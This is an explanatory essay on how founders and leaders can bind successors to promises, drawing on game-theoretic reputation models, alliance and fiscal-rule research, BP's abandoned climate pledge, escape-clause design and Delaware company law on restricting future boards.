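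Caruana and Einav proved that games like this one, with two players and two options each, have only one equilibrium that survives backward induction, and that the order in which the players move doesn't affect it. They also found that a player may put off a change she already intends to make, even though the penalty for changing grows as she waits, because changing early would give her opponent time to respond.

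The model also applies to a promise that a successor inherits. Suppose the data company has promised to delete its records on 31 December. Breaking the promise would cost it £2 million in January but £12 million in November, because by then customers have renewed their contracts in reliance on it. If the company could make £10 million from the data, a new chief executive who arrives in January will cancel the deletion, while one who arrives in November will go through with it. If the promise has no date, the cost of breaking it may stay low for years. Even a rising cost does little to protect the promise if the gain from breaking it rises faster, as it could if the records became more valuable every month.

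### What to check before relying on a penalty

Many promises apply only under a stated condition, which lawyers call a trigger. The chemical company's promise to close its plant, for example, applied only after a leak. Before relying on the penalty for breaking such a promise, a founder can check whether outsiders could tell both that the trigger had occurred and that the company had broken its promise, and whether the enforcer would gain by waiving the penalty.

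A vague trigger lets a successor evade a promise without openly breaking it. If the company has promised to close the plant "if it becomes dangerous", she can say that the plant is still safe, and an honest observer may be unable to prove her wrong. A promise to close it after any leak of more than ten litres is harder to evade, provided that somebody other than the manager measures the leak.

Outsiders also need to be able to see a breach. A closed plant is easy to check from the road, but a company can copy and sell a database without leaving any visible sign. Public statements don't solve this problem. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that an AI developer's declaration that it will behave ethically can't by itself signal ethical intent. It could do so only if such declarations reliably accompanied ethical conduct. Published frameworks and outside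 evaluators can help by giving people something definite to compare with the company's conduct.

Together, these weaknesses make the successor less likely to pay the penalty than any one of them would alone. Suppose outsiders have an 80 per cent chance of recognising the trigger and, if they do, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a breach, after which there is a 50 per cent chance that the enforcer will insist on the penalty. A successor who breaks the commitment then has a 32 per cent chance of paying. To outweigh a £10 million gain from breaking it, the penalty would have to be at least £31.25 million. About £15.6 million would be enough if the enforcer were certain to insist, but no penalty would be large enough if the enforcer were certain to waive it without asking for anything in return.

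## Who is blamed when a new leader breaks an old promise

Many promises have no enforcer who could insist on a penalty or waive it. If the data company sells its customers' records, the main risk is that it will lose customers and attract fewer new ones. But a new chief executive can tell customers that the promise was her predecessor's, not hers. If they accept this, the company loses very little by breaking the promise, and *R* falls below *T*. Reputation therefore binds a successor only if outsiders still hold the company to the promise after the leader who made it has left.

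### A name that each owner wants to sell

In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), the economist David Kreps explained why successive short-term owners might all protect the same reputation. In his model, as summarised in the online notes *Kreps (1990)* (2010), a seller who will trade only briefly has no future custom to lose, so he would cheat, and customers who foresee this won't trust him. Kreps's solution was to attach the reputation to a name that outlives the seller. The seller buys the name when he starts and can sell it for the same price when he leaves, unless he has cheated customers, in which case nobody will buy it.

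Suppose the data company's name for privacy brings in an extra £1.5 million a year, and each owner values a pound received next year at 90p today. The name will then sell for £15 million, because a buyer gets £1.5 million in the first year and can resell the name a year later for £15 million, which is worth £13.5 million today. An owner would gain £10 million by selling the customers' data but would lose that £13.5 million, so she keeps the promise.

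In general, if the name brings in *v* a year and a pound next year is worth *δ* today, she keeps the promise when *δv*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T*, where the left-hand side is *R*, her cost of breaking it. With *δ* at 0.9, the name must bring in at least £1.11 million a year to outweigh a £10 million temptation. The condition is the same for an owner who means to stay for ever, because she would lose *v* every year from the next year onwards. A departing owner cares about the years after she leaves because the name's earnings in those years affect the resale price.

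A salaried chief executive doesn't sell the company's name when she leaves. If she owns 1 per cent of the shares, she gains £100,000 and loses £135,000 by selling the data. A £50,000 bonus for raising this year's profit would therefore make the sale worthwhile for her. An owner may also escape the loss if she sells the company before customers discover the breach. The buyer will then have paid £15 million for a worthless name.

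The argument also works only if there is a buyer at every stage. Suppose everyone knows that the name will be worthless after 2040. The last owner will have nothing to sell, so she will break the promise. Customers foresee this and won't trust her, so she would pay nothing for the name. The owner before her therefore has nothing to protect either.

A good name doesn't prove that its present owner is honest. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which customers can't see when a firm changes hands. Names are valuable and owners trade them, but there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names. Roughly, if only honest people bought them, customers would trust any firm with a good name, so dishonest people would want to buy one too. The data company's reputation could therefore attract a buyer who intends to use it up.

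### Colleagues who stay behind

Leaders may also keep a promise because of what their colleagues will do. In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, Cremer (1986) argued that people with short careers cooperate more when their organisation will outlast them.

Suppose each partner in a small firm serves one year as a junior and one as a senior. A junior can do a job that costs him 3 in effort and benefits the senior by 5. If he refuses, his own junior won't help him the following year, so a junior who helps gives up 3 now in return for 5 later. The next junior has no reason to help someone who refused, since refusing saves her the effort and her own junior won't punish her for it. But nobody can punish a senior, who is about to retire. This is why it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, as Crémer found.

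Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, showed that almost any outcome that benefits all the players can survive in such an organisation if their careers and the periods in which they overlap are long enough. A board that replaces one director a year meets this condition better than one that a hostile bidder replaces all at once. However, the players in these models are the organisation's own members, so directors who can sustain cooperation with each other could use it either to keep the company's promises or to help each other hide that they have broken them.

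### Newcomers who inherit distrust

A successor may also inherit a bad reputation she did nothing to earn. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993) models groups whose members' individual records are only partly visible to outsiders, who therefore also judge each member by the group's past behaviour. Outsiders could ignore the group if they knew each member's full record, but if they knew nothing about individuals, no member would have a reason to protect the group's reputation.

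These figures are illustrative, but the reasoning is Tirole's. A firm has 100 advisers, of whom 40 would never sell a client's secrets, 10 always would, and 50 would if it paid. Each year 10 advisers leave and a similar mix replaces them. A client has an even chance of finding out whether an adviser has ever cheated, but can't tell how long he has worked at the firm. Clients hand over sensitive files only if they think the adviser is at least 80 per cent likely to be honest. Otherwise they give him routine work.

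In normal times the 50 behave well, and about 94 per cent of the advisers with clean-looking records are honest. If secrets fetch an enormous price for one year and all 50 sell them, they carry on cheating afterwards, because their records are already spoiled and further offences don't make exposure any more likely. The next year, only 62 per cent of advisers with clean-looking records are honest. Even if every newcomer behaved perfectly, the figure wouldn't reach 80 per cent until the eighth year.

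A newcomer who arrives in the first year after the scandal therefore faces seven years of routine work, however well he behaves. Suppose he can make 3 a year by selling secrets, and sensitive work would be worth 10 a year more to him than routine work. Cheating for those seven years is worth 13.8 to him, and the most he can lose afterwards is 11.5. Both figures allow for the chance that he leaves and discount each year's delay by 5 per cent. He cheats, so the next year's newcomers join a firm that is no more honest, and they cheat too. The distrust persists after everyone who took part in the original scandal has gone.

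Tirole also found that a brief crackdown can fail to restore trust, because clients need to see good behaviour for longer than the crackdown lasts. In another version of the model, customers see only the average quality of a firm's products, and workers behave well because the firm may fire them. Workers have more to lose at a trusted firm, because it can charge more and share the proceeds with them, which a distrusted firm can't do. After a lapse, the firm may be able to recover only by dismissing everyone, including the honest workers.

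*The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) extended the model to conditions that change at random. A group with a good reputation can keep it when conditions worsen, while a group with a poor reputation may gain nothing when conditions improve. The early leaders therefore matter most to a founder who relies on reputation to bind her successors. If one of them breaks a promise and customers stop believing the company, the next leader has little trust left to lose, and *R* is lower for every promise she inherits.

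### Punishing the leader and forgiving the organisation

Outsiders sometimes drop a grudge when the leader changes. King Hussein of Jordan refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq, and after the Gulf War the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered the new government money and trade, although his son Abdullah changed few if any policies. McGillivray and Smith (2000) used this case in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* to introduce a theory in which the punishment ends when the leader is replaced.

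In their numerical example, two countries get 3 each per period if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. A country that cheats a cooperative partner gets 4. If the partner never cooperates with that country again, the cheater gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later period. Cooperation then lasts only if leaders value the next period at least half as much as the present one.

Now suppose the partner refuses to deal with the leader who cheated but will deal with her successor. Her citizens can restore cooperation by replacing her, and will do so if they lose less by replacing her than they gain from the cooperation. She would gain 1 by cheating but lose her job. If being in office is worth 10 a period to her, she will cooperate even if she values the next period only one-eleventh as much as this one.

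McGillivray and Smith say that their theory applies equally to firms. If customers blame a chief executive personally and the board can easily dismiss her, she has a strong reason to keep the company's promises, including those she inherited. She starts with the customers' trust, but can lose both it and her job if she breaks a promise. A founder with a majority of the votes can stay on after a breach, so the customers' threat to withdraw their trust is no stronger than it would be against the company as a whole.

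The threat is also weak against a chief executive who is about to retire, and the board may be happy for her to break the promise. In the numerical example, if replacing a leader takes 0.5 off a country's payoff, a country whose leader cheats gets 3.5 in that period and then 3 again, whereas an honest leader would have brought it 3 throughout. McGillivray and Smith accept that citizens may want their leader to cheat even though they will then remove her. The leader refuses because she would lose her office. They rule out a deal to compensate her, partly because other countries would foresee it and stop cooperating. Companies, however, regularly agree severance pay with their executives. If the data company's board could sell the records for £10 million, dismiss the chief executive with £3 million and win its customers back, the company would be £7 million better off.

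In this theory, cooperation means the same thing under every leader, so nobody has to decide whether one leader's promise applies to the next. A company's customers do have to decide this. If they think the founder was promising only for herself, they may not see her successor's change of policy as a breach, in which case they will have no reason to punish the successor or the company.

### Whether a reputation survives a change of leader

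In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested whether people attach reputations to countries or to their leaders. In August 2014 they recruited 1,804 Americans online and described a territorial dispute between countries A and B. Depending on the version, A had either stood firm or backed down in its previous disputes with B. They also varied whether A still had the same leader, whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control of foreign policy, and which country was stronger.

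Participants then estimated how likely A was to stand firm this time. The average estimate was 80 per cent if A had stood firm before and 35 per cent if it had backed down. When the leader was powerful and still in office, A's past behaviour changed the estimate by 51 percentage points. When a different leader had been in charge during the earlier disputes, it changed the estimate by 28 points, a little over half as much.

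Renshon and colleagues expected people to give more weight to a leader's own record when that leader had more influence over decisions, and found that they did. Having the same leader added 23 points to the effect if the leader had complete control, and 16 points if the leader had very little. They repeated the experiment in February 2015 with a detailed scenario about a confrontation between the United States and Iran. Iran's past behaviour changed the estimates by 34 points overall. Having the same leader added 11 points to the effect if the leader was influential, and 5 if the leader had little influence.

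These experiments measured expectations about resolve in a dispute, not a reputation for keeping promises, and the participants had nothing at stake. They also read a short summary that made the leader's past unusually easy to notice. The effects may therefore differ in size among customers who barely know who runs a company. Their ignorance would probably help to bind a successor, since customers can hardly excuse a company because of a change of leader they never heard about.

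If a founder dominates her company, its reputation for honesty may be largely her own and leave when she does. Customers would have more reason to trust her successor if they knew that a board or a committee had made the important decisions. Renshon and colleagues suggest that reputations also attach more to the country when its leaders resemble one another, for instance because they went to the same schools. A company that always promotes from within could benefit in the same way.

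*Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports growing agreement among scholars that reputations attach to both states and leaders. It adds that foreign observers also judge leaders by what they have done at home. Likewise, if a new chief executive kept difficult promises at her last company, customers may trust her more than they trusted her predecessor.

### New leaders and new supporters

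Experiments show what observers expect, but not what new leaders do. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They counted only new leaders who drew support from different groups in society than their predecessors did. In non-democracies, such changes were associated with decisions to abandon alliances early, but in democracies they had no effect on the probability of an early end.

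This suggests that a promise is in more danger when the leader's supporters change than when only the leader does. In a company, the equivalent would be a takeover or the arrival of shareholders who want something different, rather than an ordinary retirement. The result for democracies is more hopeful because it suggests that institutions can protect a commitment even when new interests take charge. But democracies may also choose allies that all their main parties support, which would give a new government little reason to leave the alliance.

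*Terminating Alliances*, which covers alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, supports the first explanation to some extent. Leaders were more likely to violate an alliance when its value had changed, for instance because one member had become more powerful or had formed a new alliance. After allowing for such changes, leaders were less likely to violate an alliance when doing so would harm them more, as in democracies or when the alliance was tied to agreements on other subjects. Both *T* and *R* therefore seem to have mattered. A founder could similarly tie her promise to other agreements by writing it into contracts with suppliers and staff, so that a successor who broke it would damage those relationships too.

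### When companies miss their climate targets

Outsiders have to notice a broken promise before they can decide whom to blame. *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines 1,041 companies that had set greenhouse gas emissions targets for 2020. Eighty-eight of them, or about 8 per cent, missed their targets, and another 320, or 31 per cent, stopped reporting on them.

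Jiang and co-authors found press coverage of the failure for only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Across the 88, they detected no significant fall in share prices, in the tone of media coverage or in environmental ratings, and no significant increase in environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet companies had received better coverage and better ratings when they first announced the targets.

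The study included only 88 failures, so it could have missed a small penalty, and people may have been forgiving because the deadline fell during the pandemic. The study also didn't separate companies that had changed leaders from those that hadn't. But if hardly anyone notices a missed target, a new chief executive can let it lapse, as 320 companies did, without needing to blame her predecessor.

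BP's promise to produce less oil and gas was too prominent to disappear in this way. In August 2020 its chief executive, Bernard Looney, pledged to cut output by 40 per cent from its 2019 level by 2030. In February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, he reduced the planned cut to 25 per cent. BP's shares rose sharply that day, but the company also announced record annual profits and a higher dividend, so the change of plan can't explain the whole rise.

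Looney, who had made the pledge, was therefore the first to go back on it. He resigned in September 2023 because he had not fully disclosed his past relationships with colleagues, not because of the reversal. Murray Auchincloss, BP's finance chief at the time of the pledge, succeeded him. In February 2025, with the activist investor Elliott Management pressing for higher returns, Auchincloss abandoned the planned cut altogether and raised spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year.

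At BP's annual meeting in April 2025, about 24 per cent of votes went against re-electing the chairman, Helge Lund, who had held the post since before the pledge. Several shareholders had criticised him because BP refused them a vote on its new climate strategy, while others were unhappy with the company's financial performance. Lund had already announced that he would leave, so the protest could do little to influence his decisions. In December 2025 BP announced that Auchincloss would also leave and that Meg O'Neill, from the Australian energy company Woodside, would take over in April 2026.

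In Kreps's model, owners protect a firm's name because the next buyer will pay for it. Investors who wanted BP to pump more oil had no reason to pay extra for a company that had promised to pump less. To them, abandoning the pledge made BP more valuable, and they had more power over its chief executives than the people who wanted BP to keep its promise.

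## Escape clauses and the value of leaving successors free

Bernard Looney made BP's climate pledge before Russia invaded Ukraine, and he weakened it afterwards. People can disagree about whether the invasion justified producing more oil. But a completely binding pledge would have stopped him even if the case for breaking it had been overwhelming.

The main argument against binding a successor is that he will know what the founder knew and what has happened since. If he shares her aims and has sound judgement, he will break the promise only when doing so serves those aims, so she seems to gain nothing by taking the option away. (The flood plain is an exception, because the officials' freedom to build levees attracts the builders.) The founder cannot solve the problem by listing exceptions, because the events most likely to make her promise harmful are ones she hasn't imagined.

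A leader deciding whether to bind her successor has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that a free successor would break the promise when he should have kept it, and *W* the resulting loss. Let *p* be the probability that keeping the promise turns out to be harmful, and *H* the loss from keeping it anyway. Binding him prevents an expected loss of *qW* but adds an expected loss of *pH*, so it is worthwhile only if *qW* > *pH*.

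Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a free successor would sell the data company's records for a bad reason, which would do £40 million of damage. Binding him then saves £12 million on average. But medical researchers might one day need the records to trace a drug's side effects, and a bound successor would have to refuse them, which would do £100 million of damage. If the chance of this is 5 per cent, binding him costs £5 million on average and is still worthwhile, but if it is 20 per cent, binding him costs £20 million and the founder should leave him free. The break-even chance is 12 per cent, and the founder is less able to estimate the chance of such a need than any other number in the calculation.

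Whether binding is worthwhile also depends on who the successor is. Binding a chosen heir who had only a 10 per cent chance of selling wrongly would save £4 million, which isn't enough to justify it even when *p* is 5 per cent. Binding a hostile replacement who was 80 per cent likely to sell would save £32 million and be worthwhile in both cases. Binding would cost half as much if a free successor had only an even chance of recognising the researchers' need and helping them, instead of being certain to do so, as assumed here.

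Schaumburg and Tambalotti's *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (2003) models policymakers who make good plans and then give in to temptation with a constant probability, much like *q*. Real policymakers also worry about *p*. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan's *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (1992) says that the cost of breaking a strong commitment is a key reason governments avoid making one. Reiter found a similar reluctance in military alliances, and Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has argued against rigid commitments by AI developers.

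### A limit with freedom below it

The founder can also restrict her successor's choices without removing them all. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) looked for the best compromise between the two for someone who will learn later how badly she needs money but will also be tempted to spend too much. If outsiders could verify her needs, a contract could specify her spending in each case. But only she knows them, so the rule can only limit her choices.

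They found that the best rule always makes her save some minimum amount. For many patterns of need, the rule only has to set this minimum, and she can decide how much more to save. They apply the same reasoning to constitutions that cap government spending.

Suppose a founder leaves her company a reserve fund for emergencies. In any year the company is equally likely to need any amount from nothing to £100 million, and only the chief executive will know how much. He always wants £10 million more than the company needs. Suppose the harm from taking the wrong amount grows with the square of the error. Fixing the withdrawal at £50 million would do more than eight times as much harm, on average, as letting him take whatever he liked.

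The best rule lets him take any amount up to £90 million. The company could never need more than £100 million, so he should not be allowed to take £105 million. The cap should be lower still because it affects him only when the company needs more than £80 million, and in those cases it needs £90 million on average. If he wanted £30 million too much, the best cap would be £70 million. If he wanted £50 million too much, the best cap would be £50 million, and he would have no choice left because he would take the full amount every time. Amador and colleagues found that the cap should be lower when the temptation is greater.

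Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the original results. They showed that the best rule sometimes also makes people waste money, even when their need is greatest. For example, the company might charge a fee on large withdrawals, even though the fee benefits nobody.

The best rule is more complicated if a need this year makes a need next year more likely. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, Halac and Yared (2014) studied governments that are tempted to overspend and found that the threat of lax rules next year can discourage overspending this year. Suppose a government's needs are either high or low, with an 80 per cent chance of staying the same next year. Without a strict limit, next year's government will waste £10 million if its needs are low. A government with low needs today therefore expects lax rules to cost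 £8 million, while one with high needs expects them to cost £2 million. If overspending today is worth £5 million to the government with low needs, the threat will stop it from overspending, but the government with high needs can still spend. If needs were unrelated from year to year, both governments would expect lax rules to cost £5 million, so the threat would discourage a government with real needs as much as one that falsely claimed them.

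But once next year arrives, the government has no reason to carry out the threat. Before it learns its needs, it would rather replace the lax rules with a sensible debt limit. Halac and Yared show that each government, choosing afresh, would pick a simple debt limit. The founder's more elaborate rule is better only if she can stop her successors from simplifying it. The elaborate rule can also do great damage, because a long run of high needs repeatedly weakens discipline and can leave the government with as much debt as it can carry.

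Their model also applies to changes of leadership, because the government's bias towards present spending can represent its chance of losing office.

### What an escape should cost

An escape clause is a stated condition under which a leader may set a commitment aside. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed penalising a leader for using the clause, instead of trying to list every emergency. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. He keeps inflation low but would do too little in a severe slump. The government can dismiss him, but it suffers a penalty if it does. In ordinary times dismissing him isn't worth the penalty, so he does as he thinks best. In an extreme slump it would be, so he gives way to avoid dismissal, and the clause can work without being used.

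The cost of using an escape clause has to be high enough to discourage its use in ordinary times and low enough to permit it in an emergency. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld 1991) explains how to set this cost for a government that has promised to hold its currency at a fixed rate. The designer first decides how bad a slump must be before devaluation is acceptable, then sets the cost equal to what the policymaker would gain by devaluing in a slump of exactly that severity. The policymaker will then devalue only in a slump worse than that.

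Suppose selling the data would be worth £3 million to the data company in a normal year, £10 million in a poor one and £60 million in a crisis that threatened to bankrupt it. A sale would cost customers £15 million. The founder might set the price of escape higher, at £20 million, because customers who expect more frequent sales will trust the company less even in years when it sells nothing. The company would then sell only in the crisis.

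This works only if the successor gains more from a breach when the need the founder had in mind is greater. A price allows the most profitable breaches, which may not be the most justified. If an advertiser offered £60 million in a normal year, the company would pay the £20 million and sell, but it would turn away the medical researchers if they could pay nothing.

Who pays the penalty also matters. A company in crisis can hardly afford £20 million, and paying it does nothing for customers unless the money goes to them. Obstfeld argues that the policymaker must bear the penalty personally, for example through a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. A chief executive who owns 1 per cent of the shares gains £200,000 from a £20 million sale, so forfeiting £200,000 of his pay would affect him as much as a £20 million charge on the company.

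Often the available penalties hurt everyone. When a government breaks a fiscal rule and investors charge it more for its debt, its citizens suffer too. Halac and Yared (2022) found in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* that with such penalties, the best rule under certain conditions is a borrowing limit with the harshest available penalty for any breach. If penalties fell only on the government and could be large enough, graded penalties would produce the ideal outcome.

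They also found that if the available penalties are weak and severe shocks are rare, society is better off setting a tight limit and accepting that governments will sometimes break it. A breach therefore doesn't prove that a rule is badly designed. By the International Monetary Fund's count, governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time. But breaches can still damage a rule. Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, and the next administration went on ignoring it.

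### Who decides whether there is an emergency

A successor who can judge for himself whether an emergency has come will tend to declare one when it suits him. Obstfeld identified a further problem, which arises even if the founder has set the cost of escape correctly. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages to offset the higher prices it would bring. If the government then holds the exchange rate, those wages put people out of work. This makes devaluing more attractive, so the government devalues, as the workers expected.

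In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, the best arrangement leads to devaluation in 13.5 per cent of periods. With the same penalty, the economy could instead settle into a pattern in which workers expect devaluation much more often and it happens in 44.6 per cent of periods. His measure of economic loss is 1.90 for the good outcome, 2.65 for the bad outcome and 2.16 for an exchange rate that the government can never change. A founder who fears the bad outcome might therefore prefer no escape clause at all.

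A company could have the same problem. If customers expect the data company to use its escape clause, the more cautious ones will leave early. The company then has fewer customers to lose by selling the data, so it is more likely to sell.

One solution is an outside audit, which Halac and Yared (2016) add to the problem of the biased spender in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets him spend freely up to a limit and exceed it only if an audit shows that he needs to. Under the £70 million cap in the earlier example, a company that needed £100 million would have been £30 million short. An audit would let it get the full amount and would stop a chief executive with a smaller need from claiming a larger one. But it is never worth auditing every request, however cheap audits are.

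When audits cost more, it can be better to audit only mid-sized requests and allow the largest without an audit. This works only if the founder can stick to spending decisions that she would later want to revise. If she can't, the best rule is a spending limit that can be exceeded only after an audit, provided auditing is worthwhile.

*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how governments in the World Trade Organization may set any tariff below an agreed cap, but must show that their circumstances justify exceeding it. Germany has tightened its fiscal escape clause. Until 2010 the government could exceed its borrowing limit in the event of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could cover almost any recession. The clause now requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, and parliament has to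 approve both its use and a plan to pay down the extra debt. Parliamentary approval is a weaker check than approval by an independent body, because a governing coalition usually has a majority in parliament.

### Conditions and deadlines

An unconditional promise, such as never to sell customers' data, prevents arguments about whether an emergency has come, but it takes no account of *p*. The usual way to abuse it is to redefine its terms, for example by calling a sale a "research partnership". A successor may also ignore it once keeping it becomes too burdensome, as France and Germany did with their fiscal rules in 2003.

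A founder can reduce *p* by making the promise depend on evidence of danger. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI developers' commitments, recommends this because people disagree about how dangerous AI will be. A developer that doubts a danger will appear can still promise to act if specified warning signs appear.

A promise can also depend on what competitors do. Suppose the data company and its rival each earn £10 million a year if neither sells data and £7 million if both do. If only one sells, it earns £14 million and the other earns £4 million. If the data company promises unconditionally not to sell, its rival will sell and earn £14 million. If it instead promises not to sell unless its rival does, and would start selling as soon as its rival did, the rival earns £10 million by not selling and £7 million by selling. The rival then has a reason not to sell, and the data company doesn't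 risk being left with £4 million.

An escape clause that depends on a rival's conduct works only if each company can see what the other is doing. If they can't, a successor who wants to sell can claim that the rival has already started selling, and the rival can claim the same about the successor's company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included a clause that takes competitors' conduct into account, so AI developers face this problem too.

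The promise may also never take effect. If it applies only once ten competitors have agreed, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten will agree is only about 35 per cent. Meanwhile, each company can claim to be willing and blame the others. AI Lab Watch suggests that when a measure would be costly and ineffective for one developer to take alone, the developer should promise to take it if all the other frontier developers will too. It adds that the developer should explain how it could be assured that the others will act, which makes it harder to use an impossible condition as an excuse.

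A founder who expects to learn more can promise to decide by a certain date. Choi (2022), in *I'll Tell You Tomorrow*, gives the example of the United States Air Force, which was losing pilots to civilian airlines. It offered rewards to some pilots who stayed beyond their required ten years, but did not tell them what they would get until the ten years were up. By then many had decided to leave. In 2023 it announced that it would tell pilots what they would get one to three years before their required service ended.

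Suppose an employee values a promotion at 100 and has a 40 per cent chance of getting it in two years. Waiting is worth 40 to him on average, so he would rather take another job now worth 50. Now suppose the company promises to tell him in a year whether his chance has risen to 70 per cent or fallen to 10 per cent, and the two are equally likely. If the news is bad, he can still take a job worth 40. Waiting is then worth 55 on average, the average of 70 and 40, so he stays.

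When the year is up, however, the company is tempted to tell him that his chances are good even if they aren't, because he might still prove suitable and it loses nothing by keeping him waiting. Choi found that the company can make its encouragement believable by committing to promote him sometimes even if he proves unsuitable. Suppose the company gains 1 by promoting a suitable employee and loses 1 by promoting an unsuitable one, and has committed that, if it asks him to stay, it will promote him with a 20 per cent probability even if he is unsuitable. When his chance of proving suitable is 10 per cent, asking him to stay would lose the company 0.08 on average, so it tells him the truth. When his chance is 70 per cent, asking him to stay would gain it 0.64 on average.

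Choi shows that an employee who waits and is then passed over is sometimes wrong to complain that the company misled him, because he would have stayed even if he had known everything the company knew.

If a company promises to decide by December whether to close a dangerous plant, its neighbours may put off a lawsuit while they wait. Its directors therefore have a reason to sound more willing to close the plant than they are, and then to ask for another six months. The founder could make delay less attractive by requiring the plant to close on 31 December unless an independent inspector has certified it as safe.

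## Legal limits on binding future boards

If the chemical company's directors merely vote to close the plant on 31 December, next year's directors can vote to keep it open. The founder needs a legal arrangement that a later board can't undo alone, and company law limits which arrangements will work. Shareholders elect directors to manage the company, and an election would achieve little if the outgoing board could decide in advance what the new one may do. Directors also owe the company their own judgement at the time they decide, when they may know things their predecessors didn't.

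Much of the American law on whether a board can bind future boards comes from Delaware. According to Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, two-thirds of publicly traded American companies are incorporated there, and Delaware law governs the powers of their boards wherever they do business.

### A new board that could not sell the company

In August 1998 the software company Mentor Graphics made a hostile bid for Quickturn Design Systems, which made products for checking computer chip designs. Mentor offered about 50 per cent more than the market price and asked Quickturn's shareholders to replace the board. Quickturn already had a poison pill, a plan that makes a takeover extremely expensive by letting every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount. A board can normally cancel its own pill. Quickturn's directors changed theirs so that, if shareholders elected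 a new majority, the new directors could not cancel it for six months to help whoever had backed their election. The old board also postponed the shareholders' meeting by about three months.

In *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a rule that restricted one of a new board's powers for six months. The directors had argued that a new board would need time to learn what the company was worth. Section 141(a) of Delaware's company statute gives the board the power to manage the company, and any limit on the board's authority has to be in the charter, the founding document that the company files with the state. Quickturn's charter contained no such limit. Although the rule was narrow, the restricted power concerned a possible sale of the company, which the court considered fundamentally important to shareholders. The court also repeated an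 earlier holding that a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it limits directors in carrying out their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty they owe to the company and its shareholders.

The lower court had allowed the postponement of the meeting, and Mentor didn't appeal that part of the ruling. The postponement delayed the election but didn't restrict what the winners could do afterwards.

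*Quickturn* still allows boards to make some commitments that bind their successors. For example, a company can take out a thirty-year loan that later boards have to repay. Problems arise when directors remove their successors' power to make decisions about running the company without authorisation in the charter.

### The founder's contract and the present rule

The investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis. According to Justia's summary of *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, the board needed his approval for a wide range of decisions, and he could choose most of the directors and decide who sat on its committees. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that many of these terms, including eighteen approval requirements, violated section 141(a).

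Delaware's legislature responded that summer by adding to the statute section 122(18), which broadly permits such agreements. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed the judgment, but only because the fund had waited nearly ten years after the signing to sue. The court did not decide whether the terms were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis*, 2026).

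The fund could lose for suing too late only if the terms were voidable, meaning that they took effect unless somebody challenged them successfully. Void terms would have been invalid however late the challenge came. J. Travis Laster, the judge whose ruling the Supreme Court reversed, explains the court's new test in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (2026). A term is voidable rather than void if the company could have achieved the same result lawfully, and Moelis & Company could have put its founder's rights in the charter.

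As of October 2026, a Delaware board can't, by its own decision alone, take away the next board's power to manage the company. The charter can limit that power, and so can a contract with current or prospective shareholders under section 122(18) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*. The shareholders must sign as shareholders and give at least the minimum that the board asks for in return. The company can promise not to take certain actions, to take them only with somebody's consent, or to ensure that particular people act or refrain from acting. Courts can't enforce a term against the company if it conflicts with the charter, or if Delaware law, other than one rule about where shareholders may sue, would forbid it even in the charter. A promise isn't invalid merely because it restricts a power that the statute or the charter gives the board. If the company breaks the contract, the shareholder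 has the usual remedies for breach. The older law still governs lawsuits that were already under way when the section took effect.

The section doesn't seem to require the person whose consent is needed to be a shareholder. A founder with a single share could probably have the data company promise her not to sell records without the approval of an independent privacy panel. But because the promise would be to her, she and the company could agree to cancel it.

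Such a contract can remain in force after the people who wrote it lose majority control. The founders of Goosehead Insurance and their fellow owners took the company public in 2018 with a contract that let them veto mergers, new lines of business and senior appointments for as long as they held at least 10 per cent of the shares. They later sold enough shares to lose their majority but kept the vetoes. In 2022 the company appointed the founders' thirty-year-old son as chief financial officer, and its publicly traded shares fell more than 21 per cent in a day.

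A shareholder sued, and in June 2026 Laster approved a settlement that narrowed the vetoes and added a "fiduciary out", which lets the board act without the owners' consent if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require this. The board normally has to hear the owners first, and they can challenge its reasoning in court.

### Who stands behind each device

A founder can use several legal devices to bind later boards. The table describes the usual form of each under American law, using Delaware law for companies.

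| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can amend or waive it | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter provision | Shareholders | The board together with a majority of the shares | Shareholders elect the board, and anyone may buy shares |
| Supermajority vote | Shareholders | The board together with, say, 80 per cent of the shares | The same, but a large minority can block a change |
| Special share with a veto | Its holder | Its holder | The founder at first, then whoever controls the holder |
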